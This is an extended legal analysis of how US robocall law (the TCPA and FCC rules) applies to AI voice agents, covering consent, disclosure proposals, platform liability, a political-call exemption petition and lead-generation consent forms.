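Both interpretations have problems. Under Rawlinson's, a business that makes a live call and then puts the person on hold might need consent to play a recorded message. Collins's interpretation doesn't fit well with the ban on calls to home lines. That provision refers to using a machine voice "to deliver a message", and a message usually takes up the body of a call, not only its first few seconds. A voice also cannot literally begin a call, since someone or something must dial first. Collins seems to mean the first thing a person hears after answering, but he did not explain how long the beginning of a call lasts.

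### A human greeting followed by an AI agent

Suppose a roofing company in Arizona calls the cellphones of people who have not consented and are not on the National Do Not Call Registry. An employee, Dana, opens each call by giving her name and the company's and saying she has a question about the person's roof. After ten seconds she presses a key, and an AI agent conducts the rest of the call.

The majority's interpretation in *Howard* suggests that the company does not need consent, because a live person began the call. The call would fall under the opt-out rules for live sales calls, even though software did almost all the talking.

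The majority's conclusion fits this example better than its reasons do. Collins's live caller asked before playing a recording, and Howard had to tap the video, but the person Dana called has not agreed to anything. On the other hand, Collins thought a business could play recorded messages to someone on hold, and businesses rarely ask permission for that. A later court could follow *Howard*'s broad wording or limit the decision to cases in which the person accepts the machine voice.

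The table applies the two opinions to four versions of the call. The answers are inferences, as neither judge considered an AI agent.

| How the call opens | Majority's interpretation | Dissent's interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI agent speaks first | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| A recording of Dana plays, then the agent takes over | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Dana speaks, then transfers the call without asking | Probably no consent needed | Consent needed |
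| Dana asks, the person agrees, then the agent takes over | No consent needed | Consent needed, and a spoken "yes" might not be enough |

Under the dissent's interpretation, a spoken "yes" might not be enough, because the FCC requires written consent for sales calls that use a machine voice, and Arizona is outside the circuit that rejected that requirement.

The way the company connects the agent could also matter. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* reports that a federal court considered whether there had been a "secondary call" when it dismissed a claim about a recording introduced partway through a call. The company places only one call if Dana's telephone system adds the agent to the existing line, but if Dana hangs up and the agent rings back, the company places a second call that begins with an artificial voice.

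Requiring ten seconds of human labour per call would do little to limit the number of calls. If a dialler kept supplying her with answered calls, Dana could open 360 an hour, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day, nearly three times as many as a 1991 message machine could dial. The cost argument for requiring consent therefore applies almost as strongly to Dana's calls as to fully automated ones, which is a good reason for courts outside the Ninth Circuit to be wary of *Howard*.

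The FCC is considering a similar problem with text messages. In May 2026 Joe Shields asked it to rule that a texting system is an autodialer if it employs "a perfunctory human being" only to click a send button for thousands of messages an hour (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). Since *Duguid*, the definition of an autodialer has depended on how equipment generates telephone numbers, so showing that the human does almost nothing may not help Shields. A plaintiff in Dana's case would not face this difficulty.

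### Who makes a call placed through a platform

In Dana's example, the roofing company clearly makes the calls. Responsibility is harder to assign when one firm runs the marketing campaign, another supplies the phone numbers, and a third provides the language model. *Lowry v. OpenAI* raises this question. TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (2025) reports that a Virginia consumer sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and the communications platform Twilio over texts from Fresh Start Group, a company that used numbers obtained from Twilio.

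The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if their number was on the do-not-call list and OpenAI did not have their consent. The case is about texts, but if a court held a model provider responsible for texts its customers sent, people who received AI voice calls could make a similar argument.

TCPAWorld suggests that OpenAI could theoretically be liable for $1 billion a day and more than $1 trillion in total. These figures are not reliable estimates. They rest on an anecdotal impression that people use OpenAI's models for hundreds of millions of texts and calls a day, and an assumption that 1 percent are illegal. That would be a few million illegal texts and calls a day, not the "tens of millions" in the post. TCPAWorld itself predicts "massive hurdles" for the plaintiff and says such a broad class could never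 succeed.

In 2015, the FCC set out a test for who counts as the caller. A caller is someone who takes the steps necessary to physically place a call, or who is so involved in placing a particular call that the law should treat them as having made it. Whether someone qualifies depends on all the circumstances, including who decided to make the call, whom to call and what to say, and whether a platform knowingly let its customers break the law.

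The plaintiffs in the Biden case relied on the totality of the circumstances in their *Response to Motion to Dismiss* (2024), and the court found it plausible that Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation had initiated the calls. OpenAI seems further removed from its customers' calls. In an ordinary AI calling campaign, the customer chooses the numbers and the purpose, and the model generates the words once someone answers. Twilio is closer because its systems can place the call, though normally on a customer's instructions.

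Courts sometimes reject claims even when the defendant's alleged connection to the calls is closer than OpenAI's in *Lowry*. Faegre Drinker's *Court Dismisses TCPA Case Due to Failure to Plausibly Allege* (2025) describes *Matthews v. Senior Life Insurance*, in which a Virginia federal court dismissed a complaint because the plaintiff had not plausibly linked the insurer to the making of the calls. The plaintiff in *Lowry* will probably need evidence that OpenAI knew about particular unlawful campaigns and let them continue.

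The case against a provider would be stronger if its software made more of the decisions. For example, a roofing company could tell an AI agent to find 50 likely customers and call them at times the agent chooses. The company would still be responsible for starting the campaign, but a provider that supplied the whole agent would find it harder to claim that it only generated words for somebody else's calls.

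### The petition to exempt political AI calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let it and other political callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones without consent, using an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the proposed conditions. Each caller could make up to three calls to a line in any 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. Calls would have to be free for the person called.

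The group called its filing a request for a waiver, but the FCC noted that the filing also sought an exemption from the statute. The FCC can waive its own rules, but the consent requirement for cellphones comes from Congress. If the FCC waived only its rule, people could still sue under the statute.

Congress gave the FCC power to exempt calls to cellphones if they are free to the recipient and meet conditions that protect privacy. Since 2019, any new exemption must also limit who may call, whom they may call and how often. The FCC has used this power for parcel notices and bank fraud alerts. *McLaughlin* probably threatens such an exemption less than it threatens the 2024 ruling, because the FCC would be using a power that Congress expressly gave it, not just interpreting the word "artificial".

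Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, argued that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling someone about a delivery, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also said AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

The comparison with parcels is not very persuasive, because someone waiting for a parcel has usually ordered it and wants to know when it will come, whereas a voter may have had no contact with the campaign. The comparison with landlines is better, because campaigns can already make recorded calls to landlines without consent, up to the same limit of three in 30 days. In 1991 there was a clear reason to protect cellphones more, because their owners commonly paid for incoming calls. Most people no longer pay for each call,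 although they now carry their phones everywhere.

The Supreme Court considered a similar free-speech argument in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In 2015 Congress had allowed robocalls to cellphones without consent to collect debts owed to, or guaranteed by, the federal government. The consultants argued that this favoured debt collection over political speech, and asked the Court to strike down the entire ban on robocalls to cellphones. Six justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment. But seven held that the Court should remove the exception and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls without consent.

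*Barr* is therefore a problem for Club for Growth. If treating parcel notices better than political calls is unconstitutional, a court might strike down the parcel exemption instead of creating one for political calls. An exemption for political calls would also favour one subject over others, and a charity or business that still needed consent could challenge it for the same reason.

The consultants' association has continued to oppose restrictions on AI calls. It told the FCC in 2024 that proposed disclosure rules would effectively ban AI-generated calls and texts for campaigns that could not afford to comply (AAPC (2024)).

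The petition's opponents include Common Cause, a group that campaigns for voting rights and open government, and Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners. Gomez told the Associated Press that the exemption would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Club for Growth's proposed limit would do little to prevent a large increase in calls, because it applies to each caller separately. If ten political groups each called a voter three times in a month, the voter would receive 30 calls and would have to opt out ten times to stop them.

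Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that an exemption would weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but past cases support Harper's concern. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman arranged robocalls falsely warning people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. Proving that someone called without consent does not require the FCC to show that the message was false or that the caller meant to suppress votes, and it raises simpler questions than those the jury considered before acquitting Kramer.

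The FCC accepted comments on the petition until 5 October and replies until 19 October. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index. The requested exemption covers only noncommercial political calls, so even if the FCC granted it, businesses would still need consent to make sales calls with AI agents.

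## The proposal to require consent specifically for AI calls

Under the February 2024 ruling, an AI voice agent needs the same consent as a recording, so a company can obtain that consent without mentioning AI. Someone who agreed years ago to calls with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", expecting reminders, may now get calls from software that asks questions and negotiates. On 7 August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring companies to disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of each call.

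All five commissioners backed the proposed rules, including Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC. But in his statement in the FCC notice, Carr warned that AI regulation in general carried "a risk of overdoing it early on".

### What the FCC proposed

The FCC would define an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call or text in which software uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to process natural language and produce what the person hears or reads. The definition lists large language models and "predictive algorithms" as examples, and it applies whether or not the person can reply. It would probably cover both a clinic's typed reminder read aloud by a speech synthesiser and a lender's AI agent negotiating over a debt.

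The draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require callers seeking consent for informational calls to disclose that they intend to use an AI-generated voice. For sales calls, the written agreement would have to include the same disclosure, and the person signing it would have to agree specifically to calls that use an AI-generated voice. Callers would also have to disclose at the start of every such call that the voice is AI-generated. At present, callers using a machine voice must identify themselves at the start of the call but need not mention the technology.

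The proposal is loosely worded in places. The FCC wrote in its explanation that a person's consent "may include" consent to AI calls, which a company could satisfy by adding one sentence to every form in case it ever wanted to use AI. The draft rule is stricter because it refers to what the caller *intends* to do. The rule on opening disclosures would require callers to state "whether" they are using an AI voice. Read literally, this would require a school playing an ordinary recording to announce that it was not using AI, although the FCC said elsewhere that such callers would not have to disclose anything.

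The FCC left several harder questions open. It asked whether people should give separate consent to AI calls, which would let them accept a pharmacy's recorded calls but refuse calls from its AI agent. It also asked whether people should be able to opt out of AI calls alone, and whether consent that companies already held should remain valid.

Requiring separate consent for AI calls would matter more than adding a line of disclosure. If one signature covers both prerecorded calls and calls from AI agents, a person who wants fraud alerts from a bank has to accept the AI calls too. People can refuse written consent to sales calls and still buy the product, but the FCC's rules contain no equivalent protection for informational calls.

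### Fixed messages and conversations

Consumer groups made the most detailed case for a narrower rule in November 2024. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, written on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Public Knowledge, Saunders and Carter (2024) argued that most simple informational calls need no new consent and no AI disclosure. If a clinic decides exactly what a reminder will say, it makes no difference to the patient whether a human recorded the words or software generated the voice.

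They wanted the FCC's stricter rules to apply to interactive calls, in which generative AI asks and answers questions, and to calls that imitate a particular person or falsely claim to come from a particular business or government body. In both cases, the person called may be mistaken about who or what is speaking.

Saunders and Carter's main example of an interactive call is debt collection. An AI agent asks questions to find out how much someone can pay, then presses for immediate payment, while the person believes a human is listening. They warned that the software might make false statements, or make harsher demands of people of colour because of biased training data.

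The evidence for these two risks was thin. The example given of language models inventing facts was a lawyer's brief with half a dozen fake court cases, which shows little about how often a bank's agent would misstate a balance it reads from the bank's records. The point about discrimination was offered as a possibility, without data from actual calls. Human collectors can discriminate too, and a regulator could test an agent by giving it the same case many times with only the person's name changed.

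The proposal's argument about withdrawing consent is stronger. People have the right to revoke consent, but a person who cannot tell an AI agent from a human has no way of knowing there is anything to revoke. Someone who refused AI calls would also struggle to prove that a company had ignored the refusal.

The evidence on cloned voices is much more concrete, but it mostly concerns criminals. In 2023 a mother in Georgia received a call in what sounded like her daughter's voice, and a man demanded $50,000 for the daughter's release. Nobody running such a scheme would ask for consent, so an AI-specific consent rule would do more to restrain legitimate businesses, such as a car dealer that used a celebrity's cloned voice to call customers who had not agreed to hear from that celebrity.

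Saunders and Carter also proposed linking the two disclosures. Consent to AI calls would cover only calls that open by disclosing the AI, so any call without that disclosure would lack consent. This would help enforce the disclosure, because the right to sue for $500 over a machine-voice call comes from the TCPA's consent provision, section 227(b), while the existing duty to identify the caller comes from section 227(d).

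### Where to draw the line

The distinction between fixed messages and conversations is sensible, but the groups did not define it consistently. In one passage they described interactive calls as those in which an AI voice asks questions or provides "targeted specific information". An appointment reminder would count as interactive under that description because it gives one patient a specific date and time, yet the groups used it as their example of a harmless call.

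The groups' proposal refers to AI-generated voices, so it might not apply to a soundboard call in which software listened to a person and chose among clips that a human actor had recorded. Such a call could confuse the person just as much as one with a synthetic voice. The FCC's broader definition probably would apply, because the software would be processing what the person said and replying in a prerecorded voice.

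A better test would be whether the machine responds to the person's words in ways nobody scripted beforehand. An appointment reminder that accepted "yes" or "no" as confirmation would still count as a fixed message, since the clinic would have approved both branches. A call in which an agent discussed why the patient wanted to cancel would count as a conversation. Software that only selected clips would still be a borderline case if there were few enough clips for somebody to review every likely sequence.

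### Costs and duplicated consent

The FCC itself raised several of the main objections. It noted that large institutions had collected consents over decades and relied on them for many calls every day. If those consents stopped covering AI calls, a bank with five million customers would have to ask all of them again. If one in five agreed, its AI agent could call one million people. The bank could still use recordings or employees to call the other four million, so the rule would restrict the use of AI agents far more than it would restrict contact with customers.

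Exempting old consents would avoid that cost, but it would leave out the people with the best reason to complain, since they signed before conversational agents were common. The FCC suggested a time limit as one possibility. A company might, for instance, have two years to obtain new consent.

Separate consent could also confuse people. The FCC worried that someone might withhold consent to AI calls and then receive one anyway. This could easily happen if a customer ticked "no AI calls" on a new form while the company kept relying on an older, general consent. A rule that the customer's most recent choice applies would solve most of this problem.

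Some object that the definition is too broad. Before the FCC published its proposal, Transaction Network Services, a telecommunications company, had suggested limiting any definition to generative AI and excluding software that classifies or predicts. The FCC included predictive algorithms anyway. Saunders and Carter report that many commenters saw no need for additional consent to simple informational calls, and the consumer groups agreed.

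The political consultants' complaint about the cost of compliance is not very persuasive, because adding a disclosure to an AI agent's opening costs almost nothing. A more serious problem is that people may hang up when they hear it, and disclosure has reduced sales in field experiments. But if a call succeeds only because the person mistakes software for a human, that is a reason for disclosure.

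A better argument against the disclosure is that it could stigmatize legitimate calls. The FCC justified it partly by the greater risk of fraud in AI calls, so an honest clinic might have to open its reminders with a phrase that patients had learned to associate with scams. Requiring the disclosure only for conversations and imitated voices would largely prevent this.

More basically, another disclosure on a form may not inform anyone. Saunders and Carter cite a book chapter in which Meg Leta Jones and Elizabeth Edenberg report the criticism that digital consent is "a meaningless, procedural act", because people meet so many long and complicated terms. They cite the chapter in favour of meaningful consent, but the criticism is also a reason not to rely on a sentence in a credit card application. The disclosure at the start of the call seems more useful, because the person hears it when they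 can still act on it.

### Does consent from 2019 cover an AI agent in 2026?

In 2019 Ruth opens a credit card account and signs a form that lets the bank call her cellphone about the account using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In 2026 she falls $1,800 behind. The bank's AI agent calls, asks about her income and rent, and offers a plan of $150 a month for a year. Ruth says this is too much, and they settle on $120 a month for 15 months.

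The call advertises nothing, so the bank needs only prior express consent. The question is whether the 2019 form provides it.

The bank's best argument is that the form uses the same words as the statute. Section 227(b) applies to AI agents only if their voices are "artificial", and if they are, Ruth agreed in writing to calls with an artificial voice. The bank could add that it is calling about the account for which she gave her number. In 2015 the FCC wrote that a call "must be closely related to the purpose" for which the person provided the number, and a call about missed payments on that account clearly is.

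Saunders and Carter argue that consent to artificial or prerecorded calls does not extend to interactive AI unless the person knew about it. They rely on FCC rulings that limit consent to the context in which it was given. In 2012 the FCC observed that people who give a number for service calls do not necessarily expect telemarketing. In 2016 it ruled that a parent who gives a school a cellphone number has agreed to calls closely related to the school's mission, but not to calls about outside events.

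All of these rulings concern the *subject* of a call, whereas Ruth would object to how the bank conducted a call on a subject she had agreed to. The rulings support the principle that consent depends on what the person would have expected, but a court would have to extend that principle to cover the technology.

There is a fair case for extending it. Ruth needs "artificial voice" to have a broad meaning in the statute and a narrow one in her form, and courts can read the two differently. Senator Ernest Hollings said in 1991 that the FCC would have the flexibility to consider rules for future technologies, which is some reason to read the statute broadly. Ruth was not trying to provide for future technologies when she applied for a credit card. The bank wrote the form, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them.

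In 2019 Ruth could reasonably have expected a recording to remind her that a payment was late and perhaps offer to connect her to an employee. Yodel was already advertising AI-assisted soundboard that year, but few customers would have expected a machine to question them about their rent and negotiate. A recording mainly gives information, whereas the agent also got private information and a promise to pay from her.

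On the other hand, under the TCPA a human employee could have dialled Ruth's number and done all of this without her consent. The actual call also interrupts her about as much as the one she could have foreseen. The main thing she could not have foreseen is that she might not know she was talking to software, and a disclosure at the start of the call would address that.

Under present law, a court would therefore probably find that the 2019 consent covers the call. The case would be closer if the agent concealed that it was software or denied it when she asked. A win under the TCPA would establish only that the bank could lawfully call her. Contract and debt-collection law would determine whether the payment plan binds her, and other laws govern whether the bank may record the conversation.

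The result changes if the agent hears that Ruth has several debts and offers her a consolidation loan. FCC rules require written consent, with additional disclosures, for a machine-voice call that *introduces* an advertisement. The 2019 form does not meet this requirement unless it also authorised sales calls. The bank can check a recording for sales pitches before using it, but an agent can improvise an offer during a lawful informational call and turn it into an unlawful sales call, costing the bank $500 or more each time.

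Companies can reduce this risk by instructing the agent not to sell anything, or by having it transfer interested customers to an employee. But the agent may not follow its instructions, and reasonable care is no defence under section 227(b).

### People who speak through software

Taken literally, the FCC's 2024 test for an artificial voice could require someone who types sentences into a voice generator to get consent before calling a friend. Voiceitt, which develops software for people with non-standard speech, asked the FCC to exempt such callers.

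The FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use any technology designed to help them communicate by telephone. They would not have to prove their disability, and they could make any number of calls. However, the calls could not include advertising or telemarketing. The exemption would therefore not have helped the disabled telemarketer in NorthStar's argument in *Braver*.

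The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the conditions Congress set for exemptions. A disabled caller usually can't know whether the person called pays for the call. Congress also required a limit on the number of calls. The FCC answered that people who have to be present and communicating can make only so many, but a court that reads the provision strictly may not accept that.

Saunders and Carter preferred to exclude these voices from the meaning of "artificial voice" altogether. This would avoid both difficulties and could protect people who make sales calls for a living. The FCC had asked about this alternative but was concerned that telemarketers would exploit it and that it might conflict with the soundboard ruling. A definition could limit that risk by requiring the human to compose the words and conduct only one conversation at a time.

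### The FCC's authority and the status of the proposal

The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service reviewed the agency's main robocall measures since 2024. It listed the February 2024 ruling but no rule on AI-specific consent.

The FCC has since turned to other priorities. In October 2025 the commissioners unanimously proposed to "simplify, streamline, or eliminate" several TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), proposed in July, concerns the telephone companies that carry robocalls. The agency has also been considering Club for Growth's petition. EPIC, which supported the 2024 proposal for interactive calls, urged the FCC to reject the petition entirely.

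Carr's position doesn't rule out the 2024 proposal. That July, he described robocalls as an area where the FCC had clear authority over AI, according to Communications Daily (2024). But his statement on the proposal warned against AI-specific rules for problems that are not limited to AI. Soundboard calls, which used no AI voice, led people to believe they were speaking to a live human, so by that standard a disclosure rule should cover every machine voice that imitates a live caller.

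The legal basis for the proposal is also weaker than it was in 2024. Saunders and Carter argued that the FCC had ample authority to define "prior express consent" as informed consent because Congress had instructed it to implement section 227(b). Two months later the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a different FCC consent rule because it exceeded the agency's powers. After *McLaughlin* and *Bradford*, a court could decide for itself that someone who expressly agrees to an "artificial voice" has given all the consent the statute requires.

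The disclosure at the start of each call has a firmer legal basis. Section 227(d) requires the FCC to set technical and procedural standards for systems that transmit artificial or prerecorded messages, and those standards must already require callers to identify themselves at the beginning. Requiring callers to add that the voice is AI-generated would be a modest extension. However, the FCC asked whether prescribing exact words would raise First Amendment concerns.

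### Bills and state law

Two bills in the House of Representatives would settle parts of this question by statute. H.R. 1027, the QUIET Act, would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. It would also double the maximum penalties for certain violations in which someone uses AI to impersonate a person or organisation with intent to defraud or cause harm. H.R. 334 would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller and give a telephone number or address. The calling system would also have to release the line within five seconds of being notified that the person had hung up.

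H.R. 334 would change little in practice, because the FCC already applies its rules for artificial voices to AI. The bill would mainly help by giving those rules a statutory basis that courts could not set aside simply by disagreeing with the FCC. Neither bill would require separate consent for AI calls. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of 12 May 2026, neither the House nor the Senate had held a hearing specifically on robocalls in the current Congress. It also states in the same report that a cloned-voice call is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer. This is misleading, because section 227(b) applies to calls using an artificial voice with or without an autodialer.

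Utah had already passed a disclosure law by 2024. According to Saunders and Carter, it requires businesses in certain transactions to tell people they are interacting with generative AI, and to say so aloud at the start of a spoken exchange.

| Measure | AI calls it concerns | Consent that mentions AI | AI disclosure in the call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCC proposal, 2024 | All outbound calls with an AI-generated voice | Required | Required |
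| Consumer groups' version | Outbound conversations and imitated voices | Required | Required |
| H.R. 1027 | Robocalls in which AI emulates a human | Not required | Required |
| H.R. 334 | AI-generated messages | Not required | Not required, but callers must identify themselves |
| Utah's 2024 law | Certain transactions in which generative AI interacts with a person | Not required | Required |

A federal disclosure rule could weaken state laws such as Utah's. The TCPA generally lets states impose stricter rules on machine-voice calls within their borders, but it makes an exception for the FCC's technical standards under section 227(d). If the FCC used that section to require a short AI disclosure, companies could argue that they no longer had to follow state laws requiring a fuller one. Congress could prevent this by stating that the federal disclosure is a minimum.

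### When the person calls the company

The FCC's proposal would not apply to an AI agent that answers the phone. Section 227(b) restricts calls that a business makes or initiates, and the FCC did not want to burden the automated customer service that many companies already use.

If Ruth calls the bank about her missed payments, the same agent can ask her the same questions and negotiate the same plan. The bank would not need her consent and, under the FCC's proposal, would not have to disclose that she was talking to software. It makes sense not to require consent, because Ruth chose when to call and nobody interrupted her. But she is just as likely to mistake the agent for a human as if the bank had called her, so the case for disclosure is equally strong. Utah's law seems better suited here because it applies to the interaction, whoever placed the call.

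Companies could also use the gap to avoid the consent rule. A lender could text thousands of borrowers asking them to ring about their accounts, and have an AI agent take the calls. Under *Duguid*, section 227(b) would not require consent for texts to a stored list of borrowers. Because the borrowers would place the calls, the agent could hold conversations that would have needed consent if the lender had dialled.

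## Consent collected through lead-generation websites

Much of the consent behind marketing calls comes from websites that offer to compare insurance, loans or home repairs. Lead generators, businesses that collect and sell people's contact details and consent, run many of these sites. A visitor describes what they want to buy, agrees to hear from the site's partners, and leaves a phone number. The site's software then matches the visitor with sellers, who buy this information as a "lead". Some leads go first to aggregators, which buy from many sites and resell.

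### From a quote form to a sales call

In October 2020, Michael Dahdah used his phone to look into refinancing his home on LowerMyBills.com. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC*, Judge Murphy (2026) describes the five pages Dahdah went through. The fourth asked for his age, employment status, late mortgage payments and email address, above a large green button labelled "Calculate". The fifth asked for his name and phone number, above a button labelled "Calculate your FREE results".

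Much smaller text below each button said that clicking the button meant consenting to the site's terms of use, which visitors could read only by following a link. If the clicks formed a contract, Dahdah also agreed to calls from LowerMyBills or an affiliate, even if he was on a do-not-call registry.

The site matched him with Rocket Mortgage, which had the same parent company. He did not take up the offer, but he visited the site twice more in February 2021. According to his complaint, Rocket called him at least eight times between 27 and 30 June 2022, 16 months after his last visit. Some calls came as early as 5 a.m., and he alleged that they continued after he told Rocket to stop. He had put his number on a do-not-call registry in 2017.

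Dahdah sued under the TCPA, and Rocket argued that the terms of use required him to arbitrate. On 26 January 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Rocket. Under California contract law, which both sides accepted, the court asked whether a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed the terms and understood that clicking meant accepting them, not whether Dahdah himself had noticed them. The fourth page was uncluttered, the text was directly below the button, and the link was bright blue. Murphy also thought that people who ask for a referral to lenders should expect some further contact. He still called it "a close question", and two federal judges in Michigan had given opposite answers.

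Small differences in design can decide these cases. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the terms on websites run by Fluent. The pages were cluttered, the link to the terms was the same colour as the surrounding text, and Fluent told visitors that they agreed without specifying what action would count as agreeing. The court said Fluent could easily have fixed the last problem by adding the words "by clicking".

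The Sixth Circuit decided only that Dahdah had agreed to arbitrate. Kelley Drye's summary goes further and describes the click as valid "consent to be contacted", but an arbitrator could still find the calls illegal. Sellers will probably cite the decision to defend their consent forms anyway, because the FCC's rule on written consent also requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

LowerMyBills referred Dahdah to a sister company. Other sites get consent on behalf of "marketing partners", whose names may appear only in a separate list. In one FCC enforcement case, Urth Access made robocalls about student loans after seeking consent for calls on unrelated subjects. It listed more than 5,000 companies that might call, and hid the list on another site.

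### What happened to 105 fictional shoppers

Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, measured what happens when someone submits such a form. They used Google searches to find 105 websites offering quotes for health insurance or Medicare. For each site, they created a fictional shopper with a separate name, phone number and email address, and their software completed the form and gave the consent it asked for. In the 30 days beforehand, the phone numbers had received fewer than 15 calls combined. The table shows what the shoppers received in the 60 days after the forms were submitted.

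| Channel | Number received | Share of shoppers contacted | Distinct senders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 8,214 | 78% | 1,240 |
| Texts | 674 | 38% | 188 |
| Emails | 166 | 21% | 40 |

Half of the first calls came within two minutes of the form's submission, and four-fifths within 24 minutes. Some callers called repeatedly, and one rang the same number about 150 times.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its introduction gives a total of 6,819 calls instead of 8,214. It also reports an average of 281 calls per shopper, but even the higher total works out to only about 100 for each number that received any. The main finding holds whichever figure is right, because even the lower total is more than one call per shopper per day, compared with almost none before the forms were submitted.

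The researchers never answered the phone, so they could not tell what the calls were about or whether a machine or a person was speaking. The study therefore does not show how many of the calls required consent. It may also overstate how many calls an ordinary shopper would receive. Each call rang unanswered for up to a minute, which gave the caller a reason to try again. Someone who picked up and declined might have received fewer calls from that caller.

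Vekaria and colleagues describe the contact as "often non-consensual", although every fictional shopper had submitted a consent form. Whether that consent covered a particular caller depends partly on whether the form identified the caller. Many forms probably did not. When the researchers signed up as buyers on three platforms, they found that the platforms did not add individual buyers to the lists of marketing partners shown to consumers.

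None of the three platforms asked the researchers for evidence that they ran a legitimate business. The researchers bought 396 leads for about $1,108, an average of $2.80 each. The records included names, phone numbers, dates of birth and income fields. On one platform, QuoteWizard, the researchers filled in the form as a fictional shopper and bought that shopper's details in real time for $4. Another, Aged Lead Store, offers leads that are up to a year old for 40 cents or less.

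Some of the data was made up. QuoteWizard's form does not ask for height or weight, yet about 80 percent of its leads listed a person 65 inches tall who weighed 175 pounds. All 200 leads from Aged Lead Store had the same height and weight, and all were listed as married. A salesperson might notice the pattern after a few calls, but an AI agent that receives one record at a time would have no way to detect it and might base its sales pitch on a made-up weight.

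The websites also shared data before anyone bought a lead. On 83 percent of them, the visitor's phone number went to at least one outside company. The most common recipients were TrustedForm and LeadiD, services that record how a visitor completes a form so that a seller can later prove consent. On more than 50 sites each, these services captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions before the visitor submitted the form. They could therefore collect this information even from visitors who read the small print and left without consenting.

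In a second experiment, the researchers submitted forms for 105 new shoppers and, three days later, divided them into three groups. They called the websites' opt-out numbers for the first group and added those shoppers' phone numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry. They opted out by email for the second group and did nothing for the third.

The researchers conclude that opting out by phone helped most, because only that group had a statistically significant decline in calls over time. This evidence is weak, because a direct comparison found no significant difference in the number of calls between shoppers who had opted out by phone and those who had done nothing. The researchers also never told an individual caller to stop, so the experiment cannot show how well a refusal works during a call.

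### The one-to-one consent rule

The FCC had already tried to stop sites from using one click to authorise calls from a long list of companies. It adopted the one-to-one consent rule on 13 December 2023 and set it to take effect on 27 January 2025, according to Pierce Atwood's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule*.

The rule applied to sales calls made with an autodialer or a machine voice. First, each consent could authorise only one named seller, so a website seeking consent for Bank A and Bank B could have used a separate box for each, but not one box for both. Second, the calls had to be "logically and topically associated" with the interaction in which the person gave consent. Someone on a car-loan site could not have agreed to robocalls about loan consolidation, even by ticking a separate box that mentioned them. The FCC declined to define the phrase, expecting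 that callers who were unsure would keep to what people would clearly anticipate.

The FCC wanted to close what it called the "lead generator loophole". It argued that ticking one box doesn't mean a person is willing to hear from hundreds or thousands of companies. Some commenters suggested limiting each consent to a list of five or ten companies. The FCC replied that people would still have to accept every company on the list, and that companies could go on reselling the consent.

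On 24 January 2025 the FCC postponed the rule for a year, and the Eleventh Circuit struck it down the same day. Judge Branch (2025), in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC*, wrote that the TCPA requires "prior express consent" and not "'prior express consent' plus". Because Congress did not define the term, the court used its common-law meaning, which is consent that someone states clearly and unmistakably. The FCC's lawyers conceded that a person can clearly agree to hear from three lenders at once. Branch held that the FCC's power to "implement" the statute does not allow it to cancel consent that the statute recognises.

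This reasoning is persuasive on the second part of the rule. It is hard to say that someone who ticks a box offering only calls about loan consolidation did not agree to those calls. The reasoning is less persuasive on the first part, because the FCC was trying to write a workable rule for websites where many people do not see what they are agreeing to. It did not need to show that nobody could consent to several sellers together. Branch answered that a presumption about consent does not show whether a particular person consented. That is true, but it means courts must examine each website and each visitor's clicks, as the Sixth Circuit did over 28 pages for Dahdah.

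Branch relied on *Gorss Motels v. Safemark Systems* (2019), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that hotels had expressly permitted advertising faxes from a franchise company's "affiliates" by signing franchise agreements that allowed them. A hotel owner has much more reason to read a franchise agreement than someone pressing "Calculate" on a phone has to read a consent notice. The case shows that express consent can cover companies it doesn't name, but not that it usually does so on a quote site.

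The decision did not make hidden lists lawful. A company in Urth Access's position would still have to show that people had clearly agreed to its calls, and the industry group that won the case accepted that consent may be invalid when a website hides information.

### The cost to shoppers and small sellers

The Insurance Marketing Coalition (2024) represents more than twenty businesses in the insurance industry. It argued that people visit comparison sites because they want several companies to contact them, and that requiring separate consent for each company makes this harder. It was also concerned about small digital advertisers. The coalition proposed limiting how many businesses could use one consent and how long it would last, and clearly disclosing the businesses' names.

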